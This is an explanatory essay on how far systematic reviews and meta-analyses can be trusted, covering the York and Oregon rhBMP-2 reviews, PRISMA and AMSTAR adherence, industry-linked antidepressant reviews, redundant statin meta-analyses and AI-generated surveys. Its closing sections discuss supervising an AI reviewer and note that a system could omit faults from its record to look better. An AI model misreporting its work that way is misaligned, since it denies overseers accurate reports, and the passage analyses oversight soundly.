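Yale University organised a comparison that comes close to a controlled experiment on whole reviews. The reviews assessed rhBMP-2, a protein that surgeons use instead of a standard bone graft to make vertebrae grow together. After a controversy over side effects, including a possible risk of cancer, the manufacturer Medtronic agreed in 2011 to release its trial data through Yale. Yale then commissioned two leading review centres, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. Both received the same aims, funding and time, and the same records of 2,091 patients from 17 trials. Each wrote its own plan, and neither saw the other's methods or findings until both had published.

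Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) compared the two reviews in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*. The co-authors included members of both centres. The design removed many of the causes of disagreement that REPRISE found. Nobody had to read numbers off a graph or guess which result in an article to use. The searches mattered little, because Medtronic had sponsored most of the good trials. Both centres analysed the same 11 trials, and York also used patient data from one more, but only to assess benefits.

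The two teams differed mainly in how they grouped the operations. York checked for differences between the surgical approaches, found no evidence of any, and combined them all. Oregon analysed each approach separately and had enough trials for two: anterior surgery, which reaches the spine from the front, and posterolateral surgery, which reaches it from behind. Combining the operations gives a more precise estimate, but surgeons then don't get a separate figure for the operation they perform. Low and colleagues considered both methods defensible.

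| Outcome | York, all approaches | Oregon, anterior | Oregon, posterolateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion (risk ratio; above 1 favours rhBMP-2) | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) | 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Disability, 0–100 scale (below 0 favours rhBMP-2) | −3.48 (−6.47 to −0.49) | −7.35 (−14.00 to −0.70) | −1.98 (−4.86 to 0.90) |
| Physical function score (above 0 favours rhBMP-2) | 1.93 (0.63 to 3.22) | 3.68 (0.86 to 6.49) | 1.10 (−0.60 to 2.86) |

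York's and Oregon's estimates hardly conflict, although York reported that rhBMP-2 significantly improved the chance of fusion and Oregon reported no significant improvement for either operation. Oregon's figure for posterolateral surgery, 1.16, is slightly higher than York's 1.14, but it is not significant because Oregon divided the patients into smaller groups, which widened the confidence intervals.

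As a rough check, we can pool Oregon's two disability estimates with the fixed-effect formula. This gives −2.8, with an interval from −5.5 to −0.2, which is close to York's result and also significant. The same calculation for fusion gives a risk ratio of 1.10, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.25, which still includes 1. Separating the operations can therefore account for the difference on disability, but on fusion York's extra trial or its different statistical model probably contributed as well.

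The disagreement over cancer had a different cause, because Oregon did not separate the operations for that analysis. After 48 months the centres' risk ratios were similar, at 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) for York and 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) for Oregon, and neither was significant. But Oregon also reported a significant risk ratio of 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) at 24 months, and York reported no result for that date. Oregon warned that its 24-month finding should be treated with caution because the cancers were of different kinds, and the absolute risk was low in both reviews.

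The two centres' advice differed more than their estimates did. York called the evidence on cancer "inconclusive" and wanted surgeons to explain the small benefits and possible harms so that patients could choose. Oregon concluded that rhBMP-2 had no proven advantage over a bone graft and that it was "difficult to identify clear indications" for using it. According to Low and colleagues, who compared the two reviews, York's result could support using the product in patients whose bones are unlikely to join without help, whereas surgeons who saw only Oregon's would find fewer reasons to use it. Low and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how much the differences mattered.

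This is a single, controversial case. But the centres had far more in common than two teams normally would, so it is unlikely to exaggerate how much expert reviewers can differ.

Rankings of treatments can diverge much further. John Ioannidis, who studies how research goes wrong, pointed out in 2016 that expert meta-analysts had ranked the antidepressant paroxetine anywhere from first to tenth. This matters to a doctor who wants to prescribe the best drug, but ranks can exaggerate disagreement. If ten drugs work about equally well, adding one trial or revising one eligibility criterion can reorder the whole list while barely changing any drug's estimated effect.

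### Does the protocol constrain the conclusion?

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks such disagreements reveal a basic weakness in meta-analysis. *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?* (Stegenga 2011) starts with the reasons people give for trusting a meta-analysis more than an expert's opinion. It should limit how far people can differ in assessing the same hypothesis (Constraint), and it should be unaffected by the analyst's personal biases (Objectivity). A method can provide Constraint only if it provides Objectivity.

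But analysts have to choose which evidence to include, how to measure the effect, how to rate the quality of the studies, and how to average their results. Each choice requires judgement, and another analyst may choose differently. Stegenga concludes that meta-analysis lacks Objectivity and therefore can't guarantee Constraint.

Some of these choices look purely technical, such as which measure of effect to use. Suppose that in one trial an outcome occurs in one of two treated patients and one of four untreated patients, and in another trial it occurs in six of eight treated patients and three of eight untreated patients. Treatment doubles the risk in both trials, so their risk ratios are identical. But the risk differences are 25 and 37.5 percentage points, so on that measure the trials seem to disagree. An analyst might therefore pool the trials when using the risk ratio but not when using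 the risk difference. Stegenga notes that Cochrane's guidance at the time suggested changing the measure as one way to deal with trials that disagree, which seemed to Stegenga an ad hoc reason for choosing a measure.

Judgements of quality can matter even more. Stegenga cites an experiment by Jüni and colleagues, who pooled the same 17 trials 25 times, each time using a different scale to rate the trials' quality. The resulting effects differed by up to 117%. Cochrane now prescribes a single tool for randomised trials, which removes the choice of scale, but reviewers can still apply it differently. In another study that Stegenga cites, five reviewers used an early version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool on 163 trials, and their agreement was very low.

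Stegenga gives several examples of meta-analyses that contradict each other, including two in the same issue of the *British Medical Journal*. One found no association between a common class of antidepressants and suicide attempts, and the other found a fairly strong one. Stegenga admits that these examples show only that contradictions can happen, not that they happen often. He would still use meta-analysis, but would stop treating it as the best kind of evidence.

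Holman (2019) replies in *In defense of meta-analysis* that the existence of choices proves little. An analyst could "choose" to miscalculate an effect, but nobody would blame the method. When one option is better supported, an analyst who picks another has made a mistake. According to Holman, a method lacks constraint only if people who apply it properly fail to get reasonably similar results.

Holman examined two analyses of antidepressants that psychiatrists and psychologists tend to cite on opposite sides. He compared one of them with the original trial reports and found that it counted a patient rated "moderately improved" as responding to treatment in one trial but not in another. An outsider who checks the steps can find and correct an inconsistency like this.

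By Holman's standard, the extraction errors and wrongly included trials that Ford and colleagues found are no evidence against the protocol, because reviewers who make such mistakes aren't applying it properly. The missing rules in REPRISE are harder to classify. Cochrane recommends that reviewers state in advance which result they will take from each trial, so a team that doesn't has departed from good practice. Hamilton and colleagues reasonably recommend reporting such rules more fully. If the reviewers had written theirs down, the replicators would have agreed with them more often, but only by copying a choice that another team might have made differently. Stegenga similarly argues that better reporting lets readers see an arbitrary choice but gives them no reason to prefer it. Someone who gets different answers from an AI tool on different runs also has to work out whether the difference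 comes from an error, an unstated rule or a defensible choice.

The comparison of York and Oregon is a better test, because both centres applied the method properly. Whether their results agreed depends on what "reasonably similar" means. Their estimates were similar, but the conclusions that surgeons would remember were different. One centre concluded that the product improves fusion, and the other that it has no proven advantage.

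The evidence therefore suggests that most discrepancies are harmless if the reviewers have worked carefully and readers care about the size of an effect. Readers who want a yes or no have more reason to worry, because small differences in method can reverse the conclusion when a result is borderline. People are perhaps most likely to want a systematic review in such cases, when the effect is modest and the trials disagree.

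Holman reports an objection from fellow philosopher Saana Jukola that better reporting will not make the method objective if the tools for rating studies require arbitrary choices. Holman accepts this is possible but leaves open whether such choices are unavoidable and whether they regularly lead to different conclusions. To measure how often they do, many competent teams would have to review the same question independently, much as Page and colleagues had planned with their 15 teams.

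## Is a review that claims to follow the protocol a better review?

Defenders of the protocol can reply that reviewers who pool ineligible trials or copy numbers wrongly are breaking its rules, so their reviews don't show how well the protocol works. Holman argued this about individual mistakes in meta-analyses, and defenders could use the same argument to excuse any badly made review.

The objection is serious, but someone could use it to dismiss every review that counts against the protocol, since a critic can find a broken rule in almost any review that turns out to be wrong. A fair test has to check whether the reviewers followed the rules before it measures the quality of the review. It also has to separate claimed from actual adherence, because readers usually see only the claim.

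### A catalogue of 68 problems

*The problems with systematic reviews* (Uttley, Quintana and colleagues, 2023) covers 485 articles published since 2000 that document flaws in systematic reviews, and sorts the flaws into 67 distinct problems. It is a living review, meaning it is updated as new work appears. The first update, *Yet another problem with systematic reviews* (Uttley, Weng and Falzon, 2025), brought the total to 637 articles and 68 problems.

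Many of the problems clearly breach the protocol. In the first version, 64 articles reported that reviews had no registered or published plan, and 48 reported that one person had done work that required two. A few problems are not breaches. For example, 12 articles criticised reviews for failing to define outcomes that matter clinically, a topic the main guidelines barely cover.

These counts show how much attention each problem has received, not how common it is. Some articles examined a single review and one examined 18,959, so Uttley and colleagues do not estimate how often each occurs. They add that researchers tend to look for the faults the guidelines list.

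People relying on a review mainly need to know whether a fault changes its conclusion. Only 77 of the 637 articles examined this, and 55 of them found that the problem probably affected how people would interpret the reviews. This doesn't mean that a flawed review has a 55 in 77 chance of being misleading, because each article counts once, however many reviews it found to be affected, and researchers presumably prefer to test problems they expect to matter. A few of the 77 were only letters or discussion pieces, but leaving them out makes little difference. Of the 36 studies that analysed results across whole samples of reviews, 25 found an effect.

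Breaking some rules seems to do little harm. Cochrane requires reviewers to look for studies in any language, but Uttley and colleagues cite a study by Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues in which excluding non-English publications did not change reviews' conclusions. Other rules are untested. The update lists 22 problems, including inadequate searches and poor adherence to the PRISMA reporting checklist, whose effect on conclusions none of the 637 articles had formally analysed. The gap is surprising for PRISMA, because adherence to PRISMA and AMSTAR is by far the most studied subject in the catalogue. Researchers have repeatedly shown that reviews fall short of PRISMA, but they have not established whether reviews that meet it reach better conclusions.

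### Claiming to follow the rules

REPRISE, the project that recalculated and repeated published reviews, also tested whether reviews that cite a guideline are reported more completely. *Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews* (Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of 300 reviews from November 2020. In 245 of them, the reviewers reported using a reporting guideline such as PRISMA. Nguyen and colleagues compared these with the other 55 on 27 items, including whether the review gave a full search strategy and named its funder. For each item, they divided the share of guideline users who reported it by the share of non-users who did. They treated any ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 as too close to 1 to matter. The confidence interval overlapped that range on all 27 items, so they found no evidence that reviews citing a guideline were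 more complete.

This does not prove that guidelines have no effect. A group of 55 is small enough for a moderate benefit to go unnoticed, and more than 90% of both groups complied with nine of the items, which left little room for improvement on those. Still, few items clearly improved in health reviews between 2014 and 2020, even though the share citing a guideline rose from 29% to 82%. Those that did included the share with a full search strategy for at least one database, which rose from 55% to 72%, and the share explaining how the reviewers had prepared their data, which rose from 15% to 34%.

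Nguyen and colleagues suggest several innocent explanations for the missing details. Reviewers may state that two people screened the studies and assume readers will infer that two people also extracted the data. They may think that naming their software identifies the statistical method, even though the software offers several. Many of these details appeared only in the long document that accompanied the 2009 checklist, which reviewers may not have read. And reviewers who kept no notes can't report afterwards which figures they converted. An AI system that logs its work as it goes should at least avoid this last problem.

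Claims about conduct are no more reliable than claims about reporting. Uttley and colleagues cite a study by Bojcic and colleagues of reviews that reported adhering to AMSTAR 2, the appraisal tool. Most had critically low quality by AMSTAR 2's own standard, meaning more than one critical flaw. But most reviews in other samples are rated critically low too. *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor* (Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues, 2022) gave that rating to 122 of 208 reviews, which weren't chosen for claiming adherence. Bojcic and colleagues' result therefore suggests that the claim is a poor sign of quality, not that people who make it do worse work than others.

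Minozzi and colleagues chose 208 reviews whose authors said they had used RoB 2, Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. In 12 of them, the authors had actually used the headings of the previous version. Minozzi and colleagues deliberately used a lenient test for the other 196. RoB 2 applies to individual results, so a review with three primary outcomes needs at least three sets of ratings. A review passed if it had at least as many sets of ratings as primary outcomes, regardless of the ratings' quality.

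| Primary outcomes in the review | Reviews | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 78 | 78 (100%) |
| More than one | 59 | 17 (29%) |
| Number not stated | 59 | unclear |

Minozzi and colleagues report that 69% of the reviews they could judge used the tool properly. That figure is inflated because a review with one primary outcome passed automatically if it had any ratings. Most reviews with several primary outcomes failed. The reviews they could not judge each had a single set of ratings. If those all had one primary outcome, 79% of the 196 reviews would pass, and if they all had several, only 48% would.

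### Actually following them

*Adherence to the PRISMA statement and its association with risk of bias* (Innocenti, Feller and colleagues, 2022) measured adherence directly instead of relying on reviewers' claims. It assessed how fully a random sample of 200 reviews from rehabilitation journals met the 2009 PRISMA checklist. Reviews that met more of it tended to have a lower risk of bias. This differs from the REPRISE result but is compatible with it, since reviewers who cite a guideline often don't satisfy it.

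Minozzi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among reviews with critically low AMSTAR 2 ratings, 42% clearly used RoB 2 as intended, compared with 71% of those with high ratings, though only 14 reviews were rated high. Part of this link is built in, because one of AMSTAR 2's critical questions is whether the reviewers assessed bias satisfactorily.

Cochrane's reviews also do better than most. *Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews* examined 90 reviews behind guidelines on low back pain. The 22 Cochrane reviews met 91% of PRISMA items on average, and the others met 81%. Minozzi and colleagues found that 17 of 208 reviews handled multiple primary outcomes correctly. Seven of those 17 came from Cochrane, which produced only 11 of the 208. In the REPRISE sample, most of the reviews in specialist journals were Cochrane's, and 64% of the reviews in those journals cited at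 least one study they had excluded, compared with 20% of reviews elsewhere.

This is probably because Cochrane's editors enforce its rules. Other journals often request a checklist, but Uttley and colleagues say that editors and peer reviewers don't usually hold other reviews to Cochrane's standards. Enforcement seems to help with data sharing too. Nguyen and colleagues found that 18% of reviews shared data or other materials in journals that required authors to share data or declare whether they were available, compared with 2% in other journals. Cochrane has other advantages, such as trained teams and no tight word limit, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference. It also doesn't prevent every fault. The first version of the living review counted 22 articles that found Cochrane reviews to be better than others, and 56 that found weaknesses in some Cochrane reviews.

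The defenders are partly right, since reviews that follow the rules more closely tend to look better. But careful, well-funded teams may follow the rules and also do good work for other reasons. The studies used another checklist to measure quality, and none compared the reviews' conclusions with the truth about the treatments.

Even if the protocol works perfectly when it is followed, it may not help readers who know only that the authors claim to have followed it. Those readers can't tell whether the authors did, just as a doctor who knows only that a patient has a prescription can't tell whether the patient is taking the medicine.

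### Complete reports of poor work

A team can satisfy PRISMA by accurately reporting a poor search, and some items don't guarantee a full description. Under item 10 of the 2009 checklist, reviewers should describe how they extracted data from the trial reports, "such as piloted forms, independently, in duplicate". The item covers several details, so an assessor might tick it for a review that gives only one of them.

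*Quality of Evidence Supporting the Effects of Tai Chi Exercise*, an overview of reviews on tai chi for high blood pressure, shows that a review can be well reported and still be at risk of bias. For 21 of PRISMA's 27 items, more than 70% of the reviews complied. Yet only one review was at low overall risk of bias on ROBIS, a tool for judging whether a review's methods might have distorted its findings. The reviews did worst on two important items, the plan and the search, which fewer than half reported adequately, and high compliance on other items did little to make up for this.

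Appraising a review's conduct directly avoids some of this, but it can still miss what readers take away from the review. In a sample of 200 reviews of melanoma treatments, *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies* found no significant link between a review's AMSTAR 2 rating and whether its abstract presented the results misleadingly. AMSTAR 2 covers a review's methods, not the fairness of its summary, so a team could search and extract data carefully, earn a high rating, and then oversell the result.

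### Do appraisers agree?

Appraisers often disagree about the same review. When Pieper and colleagues had four people rate 30 reviews, agreement was only 0.30 for AMSTAR 2 and 0.28 for ROBIS, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perry and colleagues found higher agreement, with a median of 0.61 for both tools. Gates and colleagues compared three centres and found agreement between 0.58 and 0.74 for AMSTAR 2, but between −0.21 and 0.56 for ROBIS, which at its lowest is worse than chance. These last two studies used a statistic that usually gives higher values than the more common kappa, which may explain part of the gap between their results and Pieper's.

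Competent appraisers can disagree on some of the questions. AMSTAR 2 includes one on whether the search was comprehensive, and two people can set that standard differently. In the melanoma sample, more than half of the reviews received a "partial yes". Agreeing on a precise rule before starting probably helps, but another team may choose a different rule. Appraisers then have the same difficulty as the reviewers they are appraising.

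Disagreements over trials can also affect a review's conclusions. Of the 13 studies of agreement between raters in the living review, four examined whether the problem they studied affected how people would interpret the reviews, and all four found that it did. One of them, by Büttner and colleagues, reports that a rigorous assessment of bias can alter a review's main findings. Four studies are far too few to show how often this happens, but the earlier finding that five reviewers agreed poorly on 163 trials is some reason for concern.

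### What registration can fix

Because a public register shows later changes to a plan, appraisers don't have to take the authors' word for what they intended. Registers also reveal reviews that authors started and never published. Uttley and colleagues cite a study by Siemens and colleagues in which only a third of registered reviews of COVID-19 treatments had been published.

Most reviews can't be checked this way. In the REPRISE sample, only 38% reported a registration record and 4% a full plan. Registration doesn't guarantee that a team will keep to its plan, either. Tricco and colleagues, in a study included in the living review, used PROSPERO, the main register for health reviews, and found that a third of reviews had changed their primary outcome or never specified one. Readers can detect a changed outcome by comparing the review with its plan, but a team that never specified one can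 report whichever outcome it likes without departing from its plan.

It isn't clear how much such changes matter. Uttley and colleagues list Tricco and colleagues' study among those that looked for an effect on interpretation, but not among the 55 that found one. Kirkham and colleagues' earlier study of changed outcomes is among the 55. A change can also improve a review, for example when hardly any trials measured the outcome the team had planned to use. The register shows that something changed, but an appraiser still has to decide whether the reason was good.

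A register also can't rule out that reviewers knew the results when they wrote the plan. PROSPERO requires reviewers to register before they extract data, but by then they may have read the abstracts of the main trials, which usually give the results.

### What a supervisor can tell from the record

Minozzi and colleagues were able to catch false claims using only the published reviews because the reviews contained the bias ratings as well as a statement that the authors had used RoB 2. Someone supervising an AI system can make the same kind of check if the record contains the output of each step. For screening, the record would need a decision and a reason for every study, and a statement that the system followed PRISMA would add almost nothing. For extraction, it would need each number with the passage it came from.

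The supervisor also needs a rule for missing information. Minozzi and colleagues could not judge 59 reviews because the reviews did not state how many primary outcomes they had. If the supervisor assumes that unreported details are fine, it is safer for a system to omit a detail than to report a fault. Treating every omission as a failure penalises some good work, but it gives the system a reason to keep full records.

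Even if a model's written steps match what it did, a full record isn't enough to check the review. A supervisor can count the bias ratings and see that they follow from the answers given, but still needs the trial reports to check the answers themselves. The record also doesn't show studies that the system never found, so the supervisor would have to run the search again and look for them.

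## Why do so many reviews come out redundant or slanted?

Before the search for studies starts, somebody has chosen the question, decided that it needs a new review, and perhaps paid for the work. People can make those decisions badly without breaking any rule about how to conduct a review.

### Counting the reviews

In *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (2016), John Ioannidis counted the articles that PubMed, the main index of medical research, tagged as systematic reviews or meta-analyses. He also drew on earlier surveys of how often reviews overlap, who pays for them and how good they are. Between 1991 and 2014, the yearly number of systematic reviews grew by 2,728% and the yearly number of meta-analyses by 2,635%, while PubMed as a whole grew by 153%. Loose tagging can't explain this growth, because although the tag for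 systematic reviews also picked up documents such as guidelines, meta-analyses had a stricter tag and grew almost as fast.

The boom continued after 2014. Schofield (2026), in *Systematic reviews are publishing us out of a job*, gives estimates of 1,432 systematic reviews in 2000 and 29,073 in 2019, a twentyfold rise while PubMed grew 2.6-fold.

Growth alone doesn't show that there are too many reviews. Hardly anyone wrote systematic reviews in 1991, and many treatments needed one. Schofield cites a 2002 Cochrane review of single-session debriefing, which people routinely received after traumatic events. The reviewers found no evidence that it prevented post-traumatic stress disorder and some signs that it made things worse. Three years later, Britain's guideline body advised against its routine use.

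Duplication is better evidence of waste. Ioannidis cites a survey of 73 meta-analyses published in 2010, which found that 67% had at least one other meta-analysis on the same topic by the end of 2012. Some topics have many more. *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews* cites a count of 57 meta-analyses on whether a newer class of blood thinners prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, excluding those without a comprehensive search or a bias assessment. According to Schofield, researchers published 38 systematic reviews of remdesivir during the COVID-19 pandemic, though the drug had only four major trials.

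Some duplicates are worth having, because a second team can check whether a result is replicable. *PROTOCOL: When and how to replicate systematic reviews* describes one such case. The World Health Organization and the World Bank both recommended regular deworming for children in affected areas, but a Cochrane review found no important effect on key outcomes. Many people disputed this, so a separate organisation, Campbell, published an independent review, which confirmed it. The second review was useful because the stakes were high and people disagreed about the answer.

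### Twenty-one meta-analyses of statins

Ioannidis found 21 meta-analyses, published within seven years, on whether statins prevent atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) after heart surgery. In *Mass production of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, a commentary on Ioannidis's article, Page and Moher (2016) note that some of these meta-analyses had practically identical results.

Team after team followed the steps and found that statins helped, but they pooled largely the same small trials. Their agreement showed that the result was replicable but added little evidence that it was true, although a reader could easily take it for strong confirmation.

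A much larger trial, reported in *Statin Therapy in Post-Operative Atrial Fibrillation*, then gave 1,922 patients either rosuvastatin or a placebo around the time of their operation. Atrial fibrillation developed in 21.1% of the statin group and 20.5% of the placebo group (odds ratio 1.04, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.3). The statin group had more kidney injuries.

One trial of one statin doesn't settle the question for every statin. It does make a large benefit hard to believe, yet favourable meta-analyses kept appearing. *Perioperative statin administration with decreased risk of postoperative atrial fibrillation*, from 2017, compares its own favourable result with several earlier ones:

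| Earlier meta-analysis | Trials | Odds or risk ratio (below 1 favours statins) |
|---|---|---|
| Patti and colleagues | 11 | 0.41 (0.31 to 0.54) |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 12 | 0.50 (0.41 to 0.61) |
| Putzu and colleagues | 23 | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.91) |

The 2017 article calls these results similar to its own. They all favour statins, but the interval in the last row doesn't overlap with either of the others. Mixing odds ratios with risk ratios may account for part of the gap. Even so, the three estimates would have given a doctor very different answers about how much statins help, and none would have led the doctor to expect what the large trial found.

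Researchers can benefit from writing another review even when its question has already been answered. Schofield points out that new data are expensive and grants are hard to win. Applications to the UK's main public research funder have risen by more than 80% in seven years, and fewer than 20% succeed. Reviews also attract citations, because citing one review is easier than citing 20 studies. Page and Moher add that promotion committees tend to count publications and that editors know reviews can raise a journal's impact factor, which is based on citations.

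### Who writes the reviews of antidepressants?

In Retraction Watch's *We have an epidemic of deeply flawed meta-analyses, says John Ioannidis*, a 2016 interview, Ioannidis describes how drug companies based their marketing on whichever kind of evidence had the most prestige. They used to recruit eminent academics to give talks and write editorials. When doctors began to trust randomised trials more than experts, companies began influencing trials, and when systematic reviews came to rank above trials, they turned to reviews.

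For *Meta-analyses with industry involvement are massively published and report no caveats* (2016), Ioannidis and several colleagues collected all 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression published between January 2007 and March 2014. They recorded the authors' employers and conflicts of interest, and whether the conclusion of each abstract included anything negative about the drug's effectiveness or safety. According to Scientific American's *Many Antidepressant Studies Found Tainted by Pharma Company Influence*, the two people who looked for negative statements did not know who the authors were.

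Of the 185 meta-analyses, 147 (79%) had some link to industry, through sponsorship, an author's job or another conflict of interest. In 54 of them, at least one author worked for the company that made the drug.

| | Meta-analyses | With a negative statement |
|---|---|---|
| An author worked for the drug's maker | 54 | 1 (2%) |
| No author worked for the drug's maker | 131 | 57 (44%) |

Of the 131 meta-analyses in the second row, 93 also had industry links, since 147 had such links overall and only 54 of those had an author from the drug's maker. The table shows what happens when a company's own staff help write the review, but not how often the 38 meta-analyses without any known industry link included a caveat.

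A missing caveat doesn't prove that a conclusion is wrong. Companies may commission reviews mainly on questions where they expect their drug to do well, and a favourable abstract could then be accurate. But almost half of the other antidepressant abstracts mentioned something negative, so it's hard to believe that 53 of these 54 would have had nothing negative to mention if they were honest summaries.

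Andrea Cipriani, an Oxford psychiatrist, told Scientific American that these meta-analyses are more marketing than science, but that condemning every study with industry ties is too simple. Seven of Cipriani's own articles were among those with declared conflicts, and two of them included caveats. Cipriani sees undisclosed conflicts as the main problem, and there is some evidence for this view. Among 53 meta-analyses whose authors did not work for the industry and declared no conflict, the researchers found an undeclared conflict in 25%.

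Disclosure would not have helped much with the 54, though. An author's employer normally appears on the first page of an article, so an attentive reader could already see the conflict, and the abstracts were favourable anyway. Ioannidis would bar drug companies from funding meta-analyses but let them pay for other research. That seems the better remedy for slant, although companies could still fund academics who tend to agree with them.

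### Decisions outside the protocol

The protocol mainly governs how reviewers answer a question. It has much less effect on who asks the question, whether anyone needs the answer, which of several defensible methods the reviewers choose, and how they word the result.

Suppose a company that sells iron tablets wants a review of the four invented trials from earlier. It can ask whether iron beats a placebo, but not whether its tablets beat a cheaper brand. It can hire a team that prefers to count only first-year results. As before, that excludes the two-year trial and makes an uncertain benefit significant. The team can then report in the abstract that iron cuts the risk of severe fatigue by about a fifth, without adding that nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. It can still write its plan in advance, work in pairs, and complete every item on the PRISMA checklist, including the ones on funding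 and competing interests.

The company doesn't need to know which method a team prefers. Suppose half of all competent teams would choose the one-year limit. If the company commissions one review, it has a 50% chance of a significant result. If it commissions three and publishes only the most favourable, its chance is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Someone who audited the published review would find nothing wrong, because the bias lies in the choice of which review to publish. This could well happen in practice, since Ioannidis reports that companies pay contractors for many meta-analyses and suspects that many remain unpublished. Public registration would expose the missing reviews only if the contractors registered them.

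Sponsors can choose from many methods. Expert rankings of antidepressants differ so widely that a company comparing several has a fair chance of finding one it likes.

Some organisations do regulate these decisions. Cochrane doesn't let companies fund reviews of their own products, and both Cochrane and Campbell have policies to limit duplication. But these rules only cover what the two organisations publish, so a team that can't meet them can follow the same steps and submit its review to another journal.

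### How many meta-analyses are any good?

Ioannidis ended up with a bleak estimate of what all this activity produces:

| Meta-analyses produced | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Redundant and unnecessary | 27% |
| Never published | 20% |
| Flawed beyond repair | 20% |
| Decent but not useful | 17% |
| Misleading, based on outdated candidate-gene studies | 13% |
| Decent and clinically useful | 3% |

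The last figure is an estimate, though people often quote it as a measurement. Ioannidis pieced the shares together from separate surveys and personal judgement, rather than sorting one sample of meta-analyses into the six groups. The share for genetics has the firmest basis because PubMed lists those articles, but calling them misleading still takes judgement. The unpublished share is a guess, since nobody can count reviews that companies keep to themselves. The shares for redundant and flawed reviews draw on surveys, but somebody has to decide when an update becomes unnecessary or a flaw becomes fatal. A redundant review can also be badly flawed, so the size of each group depends on which fault the person sorting them considers first.

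The 3% figure also counts unpublished work in the total. Among published meta-analyses, Ioannidis's percentages imply that 20 out of every 80, or a quarter, are decent. Most of these are "not useful" because the available trials are too weak to guide a decision, which isn't the reviewers' fault. Schofield describes an overview of motivational interviewing, a counselling technique, that found 104 reviews. Only 11 of the overview's 155 comparisons had moderate-quality evidence of a benefit. One careful review reporting this would have been useful because it would have shown funders that better trials were needed, but the other 103 are harder to justify.

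In their commentary, Page and Moher did not dispute the estimate. They thought much of the literature might now deserve the name "mega-silliness", which a psychologist used in 1978 to insult meta-analysis. Their survey had found 682 systematic reviews indexed in February 2014, and at least a third used statistical methods that leading review organisations discourage. But they also stressed that the bodies that write treatment recommendations need reviews, because research keeps growing and its findings often conflict.

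To reduce duplication, they suggested living systematic reviews, in which a research community keeps one review up to date on a public website. The 21 articles on statins could have been one page, with new trials added as they appeared. But readers would lose the independent second opinion that was so useful on deworming. Researchers would also need another form of credit, since they would no longer get a publication for each update.

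The 2016 article also states that systematic reviews remain more credible than most other articles, and Ioannidis told Retraction Watch that careful reviews by people without conflicts or fixed agendas are "not a problem, quite the opposite". This is compatible with the article's criticism of reviews, because most other articles may be worse.

### Has AI made it worse?

Ioannidis foresaw in 2016 that automation could add to the mass production of reviews. Schofield cites a 2017 estimate that a team of five needed an average of 67.3 weeks to conduct and publish a review. AI tools can now search and screen the literature much faster, which removes one of the few practical limits on duplication.

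The clearest signs of a flood of review papers are in computer science. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,063 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose titles suggested they were surveys. The yearly number grew faster from about 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and the papers' average score on an AI-text detector also rose. So did the number of researchers who posted more than three surveys in a month with hardly any collaborators. More than five reviews of one new technical standard appeared in about a month.

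Some of this evidence is weak. AI-text detectors make mistakes, and a fast-growing field would produce more surveys even without AI. Lin and colleagues also found that any two of ten recent surveys on one topic shared 60–70% of their references on average, and suggest that AI may be the reason. But two thorough reviews of the same topic should cite many of the same papers, and in a systematic review a low overlap would be more worrying.

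The preprint server arXiv evidently thought the problem was serious. In *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that it would accept computer science reviews only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that generative AI has made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results.

In medicine, the best evidence concerns articles that analyse public data. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, searched for papers that used the same American health survey to test the same link between a factor and a condition. They found 12 duplicates from 2022 and 198 from 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. Six papers within a year tested the link between a diet and lifestyle score and kidney disease. The problem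 extends beyond this survey. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, identified nine health datasets with suspicious growth in the number of papers using them, and estimated that the 2025 total was 11,577 above the earlier trend.

Maupin and colleagues show that AI could easily have written the duplicates, though they don't prove that it did. They used AI models to rewrite three published papers with altered numbers, spending about two hours on each. A leading plagiarism checker found no single-source match above 5%, the level that usually prompts concern.

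Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, no longer consider studies based solely on that survey. Maupin and colleagues fear that paper mills, which sell ready-made articles to academics, could respond by moving into systematic reviews.

There is less evidence that this has already happened. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure*, studied 188 systematic reviews whose authors declared that they had used AI or similar tools. In 92%, the authors reported using the tools only for writing. Only 42% of the reviews mentioned a registered plan. Most (82%) claimed to follow a reporting checklist, but only half of the 188 backed this up properly. These figures are poor but not obviously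 worse than before, since registration was about as rare in the REPRISE sample from 2020. The authors didn't seem to be rushing either, as the median time from registration to submission was 267 days where Bastounis and colleagues could find the dates. However, people who mass-produce reviews with AI are unlikely to declare it, so this sample probably misses the worst cases.

AI has therefore probably increased the number of computer science surveys and formulaic health papers, and the same is likely true of medical reviews. But systematic reviews had already increased twentyfold before ChatGPT, so AI did not start the boom.

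### An AI that reviews whatever it is asked to

An AI system that followed the steps perfectly would have produced a 22nd meta-analysis of statins for anyone who asked. Supervisors who graded its search, screening and pooling would have had no reason to mark it down.

They could deal with part of this problem by adding a step before the search for trials. The system would look for existing and registered reviews and work out whether any new trial could change their answer. If not, it would give the user the best existing review and explain why another is unnecessary. A supervisor can check this step like the others.

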